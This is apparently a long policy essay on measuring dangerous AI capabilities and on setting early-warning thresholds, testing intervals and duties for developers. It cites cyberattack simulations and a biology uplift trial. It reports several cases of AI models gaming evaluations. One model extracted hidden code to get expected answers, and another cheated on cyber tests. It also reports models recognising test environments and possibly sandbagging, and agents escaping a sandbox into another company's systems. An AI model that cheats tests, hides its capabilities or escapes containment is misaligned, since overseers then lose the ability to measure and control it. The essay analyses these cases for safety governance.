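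Benchmarks are far from measuring real harm because they mostly test skills one at a time. *CyScenarioBench*, from the AI security evaluation company Irregular, describes models that do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence or recover from their own errors. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* describes a similar gap in ordinary programming. When METR ran an AI agent on a few real software tasks, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review.

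A benchmark can give early warning because it tests skills that fall short of the dangerous capability itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, and that no model completed its full simulated network attack until April 2026. The capture-the-flag tasks therefore gave up to a year's notice of a complete attack, though they couldn't show when it would follow.

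To measure partial completion, evaluators give a model one long, realistic task and count the steps it completes. This is closer to real harm because the model has to carry its progress from each step to the next. The count also shows improvement long before any model finishes the task. However, the environment takes work to build, and each attempt uses a lot of computing. AISI allows 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each attempt at its simulated attack, compared with a limit of 2.5 million for the narrower tasks in its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

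Uplift trials come closest to measuring harm when the danger is a person acting with a model's help. They need volunteers, a comparison group and, in biology, a laboratory, so they can take months. METR ran one with software developers and calls the method promising for early warning of automated AI research. The developers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools were making them faster.

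Their mistake is also a reason to be cautious about expert judgement. Experts are quick to consult and can weigh any kind of evidence, and their judgement has no top score for a model to reach. But their errors are hard to notice unless somebody later runs the experiment.

| Indicator | Cost | Speed | Closeness to real harm | How soon it stops discriminating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | Low per model, once the tasks exist | Days to a few weeks | Low, because most tasks test one skill | Soon: success on AISI's expert-level tasks went from nil to 73% in about a year |
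| Partial completion of long tasks | High to build, moderate to run | Fairly fast once the environment exists | Medium, and higher if the environment includes defenders | Soon after the first model finishes |
| Uplift trials | Very high | Months | High where the danger is a person using a model | Slowly, but the tested models go out of date |
| Expert judgement | Low | Fast | Depends on the evidence the experts see | No fixed ceiling, but errors can go unnoticed |

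A developer can run benchmarks on every version of a model and use the long tasks only on versions whose benchmark scores have changed. Trials are usually too slow to trigger a warning, but developers can use them to judge how much to trust the quicker tests.

### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI's simulated attack, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, averaged 22 steps. It was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

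The step count gave about two months' warning, measured from the release of Opus 4.6 to the announcement of Mythos Preview. Outsiders had less because AISI published its post on seven models' performance in its simulated attacks only a few weeks before the announcement.

The average number of steps completed is misleading. Someone who saw an average of 16, only half the attack, would probably not have expected a model to finish so soon. Mythos Preview's three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in all ten, so the other seven averaged about 18, not much better than Opus 4.6. It looks as if a few hard steps hold models back, and a model that gets past them can often finish the attack.

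If so, the furthest point any attempt reaches is a better warning than the average. Evaluators should also record which step stopped each attempt, so they can ask what the model would do if it got past that step. AISI's chart helps because it shows the spread between the best and worst attempts and marks the main milestones.

The trend in AISI's narrower tests gave good reason to expect stronger models, but it too was a poor guide to when they would arrive. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised its estimate internally to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

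The step count could have served as a warning in March only if someone had decided beforehand that halfway was close enough to act on. AISI reported the steps as research findings and advised organisations to improve their basic security. It did not set a number of steps at which anyone would have to act, and choosing that number is itself a problem.

In May, AISI reported that a later version (checkpoint) of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The earlier checkpoint had failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its failure was almost no evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A developer that tests each named model only once would miss this kind of improvement between checkpoints.

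If evaluators count the steps a model completes but always start it at the beginning of an attack, they don't measure what it could do starting halfway. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model building on progress another model had already made against a target. A model that can't manage the early steps may still be dangerous on a network that somebody else has broken into. Evaluators could check this by starting some attempts from later points in the attack.

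Finishing The Last Ones does not show that a model can attack the "reasonably hardened" targets in OpenAI's High level. The simulated network is small and has no active defenders. The model starts with access to the network and is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

For that reason, the first complete attack is itself a good indicator. It is easy to recognise and comes before the more dangerous ability, though perhaps not long before. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* mentions a swarm of autonomous agents that recently kept up a complete intrusion for several days, across several security boundaries.

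### A trial in a biology laboratory

Biology is harder to measure because the outcome also depends on the attacker's hands-on skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work that has both good and harmful uses. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the models' safety filters. Participants worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

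The main measure was the share of people who completed the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant, which a developer could mistake for proof that the models gave no uplift.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect, though, because so few people completed the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance would require roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as the trial had, assuming the same completion rate in the internet group.

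After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore reduce the chance of success by about a quarter, or multiply it by more than two and a half. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%.

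Suppose a developer had promised to start a warning stage if AI made novices at least 1.5 times as likely to succeed. The trial's best estimate is just below that level, but a large part of the interval is above it. The developer would therefore start the warning stage if it required proof of safety, but not if it required proof of danger. If the level were instead a fivefold increase, the trial would be fairly good evidence that these models, used by these novices, had not reached it.

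This result is only partly reassuring, because participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More skilled users might have got more help. The results also appeared in the same month as Opus 4.6, when the models tested were already out of date. But the trial simplified some tasks and left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so a real attacker would face harder work.

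As with the simulated network attack, measuring partial progress showed a difference that measuring completion did not. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of them. The exception was the last step of molecular cloning, and getting more people further through the work doesn't guarantee that more of them will finish it.

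Most biology benchmarks test planning, such as designing a laboratory protocol or working out why one failed, and leading models already outperform experts on some of them. Hands-on execution depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping cells free of contamination and judging by eye whether they are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. One possible interpretation is that models have solved the planning and only execution holds novices back.

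The trial's results don't divide neatly between planning and hands-on work. AI seemed to help most clearly with cell culture, a hands-on task, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Even this difference was not quite statistically significant. In molecular cloning, which involves more planning, the models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Developers should therefore test planning and execution separately.

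In a companion survey, subject specialists and people with strong forecasting records underestimated how hard the work was. They predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, which means they expected AI to more than double the completion rate. A developer that relied on their forecast alone might well have started a warning stage. The trial gives no support for an effect that large on completion, but it was too small to rule out a doubling, so it doesn't prove that the warning would have been a false alarm.

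### When a score is too low or too high

A capable model will score poorly if evaluators don't draw out its best performance. For current models, doing so depends heavily on how many tokens evaluators let the model use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets far larger than usual. Larger budgets raised scores substantially in several fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics, and newer models generally scored higher at those budgets.

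AISI's chart of The Last Ones shows the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, older models such as GPT-4o stop improving early, while the newest climb steeply past one million tokens. A test with a small fixed token budget can therefore underestimate each new generation's ability by more than the last. This is particularly bad for a warning stage because misses become more likely as models become more dangerous.

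McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of performance against computing used instead of a single score. Results at high computing budgets show what a well-funded attacker could do with the model, and results at low budgets show what people with few resources could do. METR (2026), however, considers a single score good enough where spending more on computing barely changes the result.

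Faulty tests can lower scores too. AISI increasingly reads transcripts of models' attempts as well as counting passes, partly because a bug can stop a model from completing a task it could otherwise do.

A score can also be too high. If test questions are in the training data, a model may recall the answers, a problem known as contamination. METR keeps some of its tasks private, and when it tests open-source models it uses only hosting services that don't retain the data. A model can still find the answers during the test. METR's *GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes how this OpenAI model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer to one task. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

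METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how it scores attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate is 11.3 hours if METR counts those attempts as failures, which is its standard method, 71 hours if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

Counting every such attempt as a failure may not be right for a warning, because a model that breaks into the part of a system where the answers are stored has shown some of the skill a cyber test is meant to detect. A developer should settle the scoring rule before the test, since the choice changed the estimate more than twentyfold here.

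METR eventually judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Expert judgement is a reasonable fallback when a measurement fails, but here it relied partly on evidence from the company being assessed. OpenAI also had to approve the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

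A model that recognizes it is being tested could undermine many indicators at once, because it might behave more carefully than usual or deliberately do badly. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, which shows awareness but not that the model held anything back. Test environments can be easy to identify. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment and took measures to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

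If a model were hiding its abilities, more tests of the same kind would not help much to reveal them. Uplift trials are probably harder for a model to recognise as tests, since many people ask it practical questions over several weeks. That may be a reason to run one occasionally even where cheaper tests exist.

### When the tests run out of hard tasks

The newest models have reached the upper limit of the main test suites. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a human expert at least eight hours. Only five are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

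AISI has the same problem in cybersecurity. Its narrow suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

Estimates near the limit are also sensitive to errors in the human completion times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for such errors could lower the 50% time horizons of leading models by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%. A developer could hardly rely on such an uncertain figure to conclude that a model is just below a warning level.

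AISI keeps its low token cap because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. The cap makes models comparable over time, so it is reasonable for following a trend but unsuitable for showing that a model is safe. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that raising such caps changes how fast frontier capabilities appear to improve, so even the trend depends partly on the cap.

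A top score still shows that a model has at least the skills tested, so it can trigger a warning, but it can't show how much further the model's abilities go or that a more serious danger is still distant. Developers need a harder test ready before a model gets a top score on the current one. AISI plans simulated networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, and RAND also calls for tests with active defenders. Evaluators may not have long to build them, given how quickly models went from halfway through The Last Ones to finishing it.

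## Setting the warning level and how often to test

After choosing what to measure, a developer has to decide which score starts the warning stage. If the score is too high, a model can reach the mandatory threshold before the safeguards are ready. If it is too low, the developer pays for preparations long before it needs them. The right score also depends on how often the developer tests, because a model can improve a lot between tests.

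### Working back from the threshold

The calculation assumes the worst case, in which a model scores just under the warning level on one test and the developer takes no action. The developer tests again after an interval T, finds that its latest model is over the level, and starts work on safeguards, which take time L to put in place. If capability doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^((T + L)/D) between the first test and the day the safeguards are ready.

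The first score may also have been too low, because evaluators often fail to draw out a model's best performance. An allowance, e, covers this. If e is 1.5, the developer assumes that true capability could be one and a half times the measured figure. The warning level has to be below the mandatory threshold by both factors together:

warning level = mandatory threshold / (2^((T + L)/D) × e)

Suppose a policy puts the mandatory threshold at a time horizon of eight hours on METR's measure of task length. (The number is invented, and METR's standard scoring already puts GPT-5.6 Sol above it.) The developer tests every three months, needs two months to put safeguards in place and sets e at 1.5. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 2.4 over the combined five months. Multiplying by 1.5 gives about 3.6, so the warning level is about 2.2 hours, a little more than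 a quarter of the threshold.

A developer that happens to test on the day its model reaches 2.2 hours has five months of lead time, but in the worst case it has only two. It can estimate how much time remains from its first score above the warning level, with about five months left at 2.2 hours and about two at 3.8 hours. If that score is more than 5.3 hours, the model may already have crossed the threshold.

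Google DeepMind's published rule for setting its alert threshold is less cautious than this. Version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, ties the alert only to the next round of evaluations, which covers T but leaves out L. Under that rule, the warning level in the example would rise to 3.2 hours, and in the worst case the developer would learn that the model had passed it only on the day the model reached the mandatory threshold. The company has not published its actual values, which may leave a wider buffer.

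Developers rarely disclose how long L is, but a recent delay at Anthropic gives some idea. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company postponed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and safeguards, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Six weeks is probably near the low end for L, since Anthropic had existing protections to build on. If safeguards took six months instead of two, the warning level in the example would fall to 1.1 hours.

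The allowance e has to cover both capabilities the developer may be failing to elicit now and possible later improvements in elicitation methods. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a blog post on what good testing requires, recommends a buffer partly for these reasons. Better tools can make an existing model more dangerous without further training.

Statistical error adds to this. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, but the upper end of its confidence interval was 729 minutes, or 2.3 times the estimate. If e had to cover that too, it would be at least 2.3, and the warning level would be 1.5 hours or less. On METR's previous set of tasks, the upper end was 4.4 times the estimate, which would have put the warning level at about 46 minutes. METR narrowed the interval mainly by adding tasks, and it more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer. Better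 tests therefore let a developer set a higher warning level without taking more risk.

The formula works only if the measure is a continuous scale on which equal steps mean roughly equal progress. METR (2024) argued for such a measure because developers could then describe a safety buffer in its units and forecast when a model would reach a given point. Because the formula divides the threshold by 3.6, a developer whose threshold is a phrase such as "reasonably hardened" first has to find a score that stands for it. Any error in that score makes the warning level wrong by the same proportion. If a horizon of four hours is already dangerous, for example, the warning level should be 1.1 hours, not 2.2.

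Koessler and colleagues propose a way to choose the threshold itself. A developer would decide how much risk is tolerable, map the paths by which a capability could lead to harm, and find the capability level at which the risk exceeds that tolerance. They want these risk estimates to inform the threshold but not determine it.

### Choosing a doubling time

The four-month doubling time in the example is close to METR's estimate of 131 days for models released since 2023. METR's January 2026 figures also include estimates of about 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. The table below shows the warning level each estimate would give, and what would happen if a developer had set its level at 2.2 hours and capability then grew at that rate.

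| Doubling time | Correct warning level | Shortest lead time with the level at 2.2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 3.1 hours | About 5 months |
| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 2.4 hours | About 2.4 months |
| 4 months (the example) | 2.2 hours | 2 months |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 1.6 hours | About 3 weeks |

Researchers dispute both the four-month and the 89-day figures, partly because the trend depends on the choice of tasks. For the period since 2024, METR's older set of tasks gave 109 days, and the change to 89 came from revising the scores of existing models. The scores of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR has also timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and has estimated the rest. Even the 131-day figure has an interval of 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to warning levels between 2.0 and 2.8 hours.

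Sources also disagree about whether the fast growth will last. The commentary *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent pace to rapid growth in spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which can't keep growing so fast once it takes up a large share of all computing. Poleg, who charts METR's results, lists a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023 with data up to April 2026, so the trend hadn't visibly slowed by then. But METR's scores for the newest models are too uncertain to show whether it is slowing. AISI's estimated doubling time for cyber capabilities has fallen from eight months to under five, which suggests faster growth in that area.

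A developer has to set the warning level before this is settled. If it sets the level for a doubling time of 89 days and capability doubles every four months, the warning starts a little under two months earlier than necessary. If it sets the level for four months and capability doubles every 89 days, its lead time could shrink from two months to three weeks. When the duties in the warning stage are light, it makes sense to use the 89-day figure.

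### Jumps, and gaps in the tests

The formula assumes steady growth. In the example, it allows true capability to grow by a factor of 2.4 between the last test that triggers no warning and the day the safeguards are ready. If the next model is 2.4 times as capable as one that was just under the warning level, the developer learns from a single test that the model has passed both the warning level and the dangerous-capability threshold, and has no lead time.

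Jumps of that size happen. On METR's older set of tasks, the time horizon rose by a factor of 2.5, from 114 minutes for Claude Opus 4.1 to 289 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.5. The estimate for Opus 4.5 had an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the real jump could have been much smaller or much larger.

A developer could allow for one extra doubling by halving the warning level, to 1.1 hours. At a four-month doubling time, every model line would then spend four more months in the warning stage. Testing unfinished versions during training is usually better, because it divides one large jump into several smaller ones. This requires more testing but doesn't lengthen the warning stage.

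A speed-up in AI research would affect every warning level at once. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for automated research that a model can reach if, among other conditions, overall AI capabilities progress at twice the best sustained rate seen before. Doubling the rate would cut a four-month doubling time to two months, and a model would then go from the 2.2-hour level to the eight-hour threshold in two and a half months, less than the three months between tests. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is therefore a reason to recalculate the levels for cyberattack and biology too.

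Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how a developer can miss an AI model crossing a danger threshold. They place dangers on a single scale from 0 to 10 and give the tests a detection rate at each point. The developer's estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has detected, so it can be too low but never too high. If the threshold is y, the AI model's true level is z and the detection rate k is constant between them, the chance that the developer has missed the crossing is exp(−k(z − y)).

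With the threshold at level 5 and a weak but constant detection rate, the developer still misses the crossing just under 10% of the time after the model has reached the top of the scale. Bova and colleagues then make the detection rate collapse above level 6, as would happen if evaluators ran out of money for harder tests. The developer with weak tests then misses the crossing 40% of the time, while a developer whose tests below level 6 are four times as sensitive misses it about 10% of the time. If the threshold is above the level where the detection rate collapses, both developers miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

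This supports a lower warning level, because evaluators usually have more and better tests there. It also shows how much the necessary buffer depends on test quality. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 per unit of danger reproduce the results above. If the warning level is one unit below the threshold, the developer with the better tests has an 86% chance of detecting the warning before its model reaches the threshold. The other developer has a 39% chance, which would rise to only 63% with a buffer of two units.

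The numbers are illustrative, and real dangers don't all fall on one scale. Bova and colleagues also leave out false alarms, which makes more testing look better than it is. Still, their main practical advice seems right. They recommend dividing effort between tests near the current level of capability and tests for much more serious dangers. A developer that tests only for the serious dangers gets no advance warning of them. If it tests only near the current level, it can miss a model whose capabilities jump past that level.

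### What ten failures show

Many tests of dangerous capabilities measure a success rate rather than a time horizon, and evaluators can often do only a few runs. AISI, for instance, gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at its simulated network attack. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, because a model that succeeds 26% of the time will fail ten times in a row about once in twenty (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). An attacker who ran a model with a 26% success rate four times would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

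When every run fails, the upper bound on the success rate is roughly three divided by the number of runs, so 30 failures give a bound of about 10%, 60 about 5%, and 300 about 1%. Sixty runs at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens each would use six billion tokens.

Few runs also make it hard to compare models. The earlier version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The later version succeeded in six of ten, which is compatible with a rate from about 26% to 88%. On this test alone, the later version might have been no better, although its success at Cooling Tower suggests it was better.

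One way to deal with this is to start the warning stage at the first success. With ten runs, a model whose true rate is 10% would trigger the warning 65% of the time. With 30 runs it would do so 96% of the time. The developer has to fix the number of runs in advance, since it could otherwise avoid the warning by stopping early. (Repeated testing also produces more false alarms over the years.)

All these figures assume the runs are independent. If the same software fault or refusal blocks every attempt, 60 failures are no more informative than one, which is another reason to read the transcripts.

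### When a middle stage pays

Because of these errors, a developer can often only estimate the probability that its model has crossed the mandatory threshold. Whether it should then do nothing, start a warning stage or apply full safeguards depends on how much would be lost if each choice turned out to be wrong. The losses below are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Action | Loss if the model has not crossed | Loss if it has crossed |
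|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Start the warning stage | 1 | 40 |
| Apply full safeguards | 20 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, the expected loss is 100p for doing nothing, 1 + 39p for warning and 20 − 20p for full safeguards. Doing nothing is best when p is below about 1.6%, warning is best between about 1.6% and 32%, and full safeguards are best above about 32%.

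Without the warning stage, the developer should switch from doing nothing to full safeguards when p reaches 16.7%. At that point, both options have an expected loss of 16.7, compared with 7.5 for a warning. A developer with only these two options therefore does too little when p is 10%, for example, and more than necessary when p is 25%.

The middle stage is useful only if the warning changes the outcome enough. If a warning reduced the loss from a crossing only from 100 to 96, it would be better than nothing only when p was above 20%. But full safeguards would already be better than a warning when p was above 16.5%, so a warning would never be the best choice. With the other numbers unchanged, the loss after a warning has to be below 95 for a warning to be the best choice at any value of p. A warning that only produces a memo would probably not reduce the loss that much.

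The middle zone also shrinks when full safeguards cost less, as they do for a developer that already has them in place. If they cost 2 instead of 20, a warning is best only between about 1.6% and 2.4%, which is too narrow a range to be useful.

A developer could follow this method perfectly and still act far too late, because it bears most of the loss from unnecessary safeguards while most of the harm from a dangerous model falls on other people. If it counted only a tenth of that harm, it would put the loss from a crossing at 10 if it did nothing and 4 if it warned. It would then start a warning stage only at 14% and apply full safeguards only at 83%.

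That is a good argument for letting outsiders help choose the losses. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put 98 statements about thresholds to 166 experts. The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that thresholds should account for uncertainty. They didn't agree on how to justify particular levels or on how many tiers there should be, and several thought the right number depended on context. The loss calculation partly answers the question of how many tiers to have, because an extra tier is worth having only if its action is the best one over some realistic range of probabilities.

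Its weakness is that it depends on p, and a developer can seldom say whether that probability is 10% or 25%. Someone who wants to avoid a warning can always argue for 1%. But the warning zone in the example runs from below 2% to above 30%, so the developer doesn't need a precise estimate to know that p is inside it. The boundaries matter more later, as further tests raise or lower p.

### Testing until the answer is clear

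In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a test in which an inspector decides after each observation whether to accept, reject, or keep testing, so the number of observations isn't fixed in advance. The inspector calculates how many times as likely the results so far would be if the dangerous hypothesis were true than if the safe one were. Testing continues while this ratio stays between two limits, which depend on how often the inspector is willing to make each kind of mistake.

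For an AI model, the safe hypothesis might be that it succeeds at a task 5% of the time, and the dangerous one that it succeeds 30% of the time. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of either mistake, the limits are 19 and 1/19. Each success multiplies the ratio by 6 (30% divided by 5%), and each failure multiplies it by about 0.74 (70% divided by 95%). The developer can conclude that the model is dangerous if the first two runs succeed, or that it is safe if the first ten fail. One success and nine failures leave the ratio at about 0.4, which is inside the limits, so the developer has to keep testing. If the first run succeeds, the next 16 must all fail before the developer can conclude that the model is safe.

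The zone between Wald's limits resembles a warning stage, and the loss table can supply the limits. Under the invented losses above, a developer that starts with a 10% belief that its model is at the dangerous rate should already be in the warning stage. Seven failures in a row would lower the probability to about 1.3%, and the developer could end the warning. If the first result were a success instead, the probability would rise to 40%, and the developer should apply full safeguards.

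Wald's method stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which matters when each run is expensive. But delay is riskier for an AI developer than for an inspector sampling a batch of shells, who can keep the batch in the warehouse and knows it won't become more dangerous in the meantime. The developer's staff may already be using the model under test, and its newest model will probably be more capable. Continuing to test is safe only if the developer limits what the model can do in the meantime and sets a deadline for deciding. Without a deadline, a developer could stay in Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" indefinitely.

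### The intervals developers have published

Developers control the testing interval more directly than any other part of the buffer formula. In the eight-hour example, monthly tests would raise the warning level from 2.2 hours to 3.2, and tests every six months would lower it to 1.3. Even constant testing would not raise it above 3.8 hours, because the safeguards still take two months to put in place. The interval also has to include the time the tests take.

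A developer that is about to publish a model's weights or train a much larger model should test then, even if no test is scheduled. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists planned increases in model size and whether the developer could reverse a deployment among the considerations for timing. A developer can't recall published weights the way it can withdraw a model from its own website.

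Anthropic found it hard to keep to a numerical buffer. Its first policy, from September 2023, called for testing every three months and set a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin measured in training effort. In an October 2024 review, kept in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company said it had finished its most recent evaluations three days late. It also said that in one domain it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods couldn't predict buffers with confidence. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions, and considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

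The missing buffer matters much more than the three days, because without it nobody can tell whether a three-month interval, or any other, is short enough. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed both shortfalls and accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later.

Anthropic then extended the interval to six months so that its staff would not have to rush elicitation. Better elicitation reduces e, but the extension is worthwhile only if e falls enough to offset the longer interval. At a doubling time of about 196 days, going from three months to six is worthwhile if it reduces e from 1.5 to less than about 1.1. At a doubling time of four months, it can't be worthwhile from the same starting point, because e would have to fall below 1, which is its value for a perfect test. The longer interval was therefore easier to defend under the slow trend than under the recent one.

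Weak tests can be adequate when a model is far below the threshold. In the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary on the 2024 changes, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team conceded that the company had significantly under-elicited its models, but argued that they were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation wouldn't have taken them across. That defence is reasonable, but only while the models remain that far below the thresholds.

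The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment once six months had passed or effective compute had grown more than fourfold since the last one. The commentary objected that Anthropic promised only to check these conditions "routinely", which set no firm deadline. Developers also have to convert compute growth into time to compare it with the time safeguards take. At the ninefold annual growth that Anthropic's 2026 policy uses as an illustration, effective compute grows fourfold in about seven and a half months and sixfold in just under ten. A developer that tested at every fourfold increase and kept a sixfold buffer would therefore have a little over two months left for safeguards, with no allowance for weak elicitation.

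In February 2026 Anthropic replaced these rules with a reporting schedule, under which it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research centre GovAI, notes that these reports cover all publicly deployed models, and internal ones that Anthropic judges could pose significant extra risk. Between reports, Anthropic also analyses any publicly released model it judges significantly more capable than those already analysed. It has 30 days to publish an analysis of an internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

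The 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that the model poses those risks, not when the model acquires the capability. Nothing in the schedule depends on how fast capability is growing or how long safeguards take. The schedule does more than the old rules to make Anthropic explain its reasoning to outsiders, but it isn't a safety buffer, and a developer couldn't use it to work out a warning level.

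Google DeepMind also dropped the testing intervals it published in the first version of its framework. Version 2.0 instead promises to test the most powerful models "regularly". This lets the company test more often when growth speeds up, but outsiders can no longer check whether the interval fits the buffer.

In a note on its policy's threshold for automated research, Anthropic writes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, which would trigger less demanding versions of the same protections. The July 2026 version of the policy doesn't set any such thresholds.

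## Deciding what a warning obliges the developer to do

Once a score triggers the warning stage, the developer has to act. A warning that only produces a memo isn't worth having, but stopping all work on the model is a lot to ask while it's still unclear whether the model has the dangerous capability. About seven duties fall between these extremes, and they differ in how much they burden the developer and whether they can be undone after a false alarm.

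### Seven duties, roughly from cheapest to costliest

| Duty | Main cost | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the tests and add harder ones | Days or weeks of staff time and computing | There is nothing to undo |
| Test more often | The same cost, several more times a year | Yes, by returning to the old schedule |
| Bring in outside evaluators | Staff time, and exposure of company secrets | It can end their access but can't take back what they learned |
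| Tighten security around the model | Engineering work and slower research | Mostly, and the next model will probably need the security anyway |
| Restrict internal use | Lost work for staff who rely on the model | Yes, but restoring access can take weeks |
| Prepare safeguards for release | Months of research and testing | It can leave them unused or keep them for a later model |
| Delay training or release | Idle staff and computers, lost revenue, perhaps a lost lead | It can resume but can't recover the time |

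A developer has to start the slow work in this table on the first day, alongside the tests, even though the tests may show that it wasn't needed. In the eight-hour example, safeguards take two months to put in place, and the developer may have only two months of lead time. If it spent the first month only on more tests, it would finish the safeguards a month after the model crossed the threshold.

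Outside evaluations also take a long time. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's agreement has a team of six working inside the company for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Four months is twice the worst-case lead time in the example, so a developer needs to agree terms with evaluators before any warning.

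The terms also determine how much the evaluators can find out and publish. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists unfinished model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems among the things OpenAI will show them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements also concentrate on alignment (whether models behave as intended) and safeguards, so checking how close a model is to a capability threshold would need a further agreement.

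OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives an idea of how expensive and disruptive security work and internal restrictions can be. In July, its agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then built stronger isolation and went through the affected work item by item. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research", and on 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused.

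OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first. Developers should probably do the same at a warning stage, because a blanket restriction would also stop the people trying to find out how dangerous the model is.

OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20% for monitoring is a share of the computing used to run the monitored models, not of all the company's computing. A developer that extended monitoring only to the model under warning would therefore need much less than a fifth of its total computing to do so.

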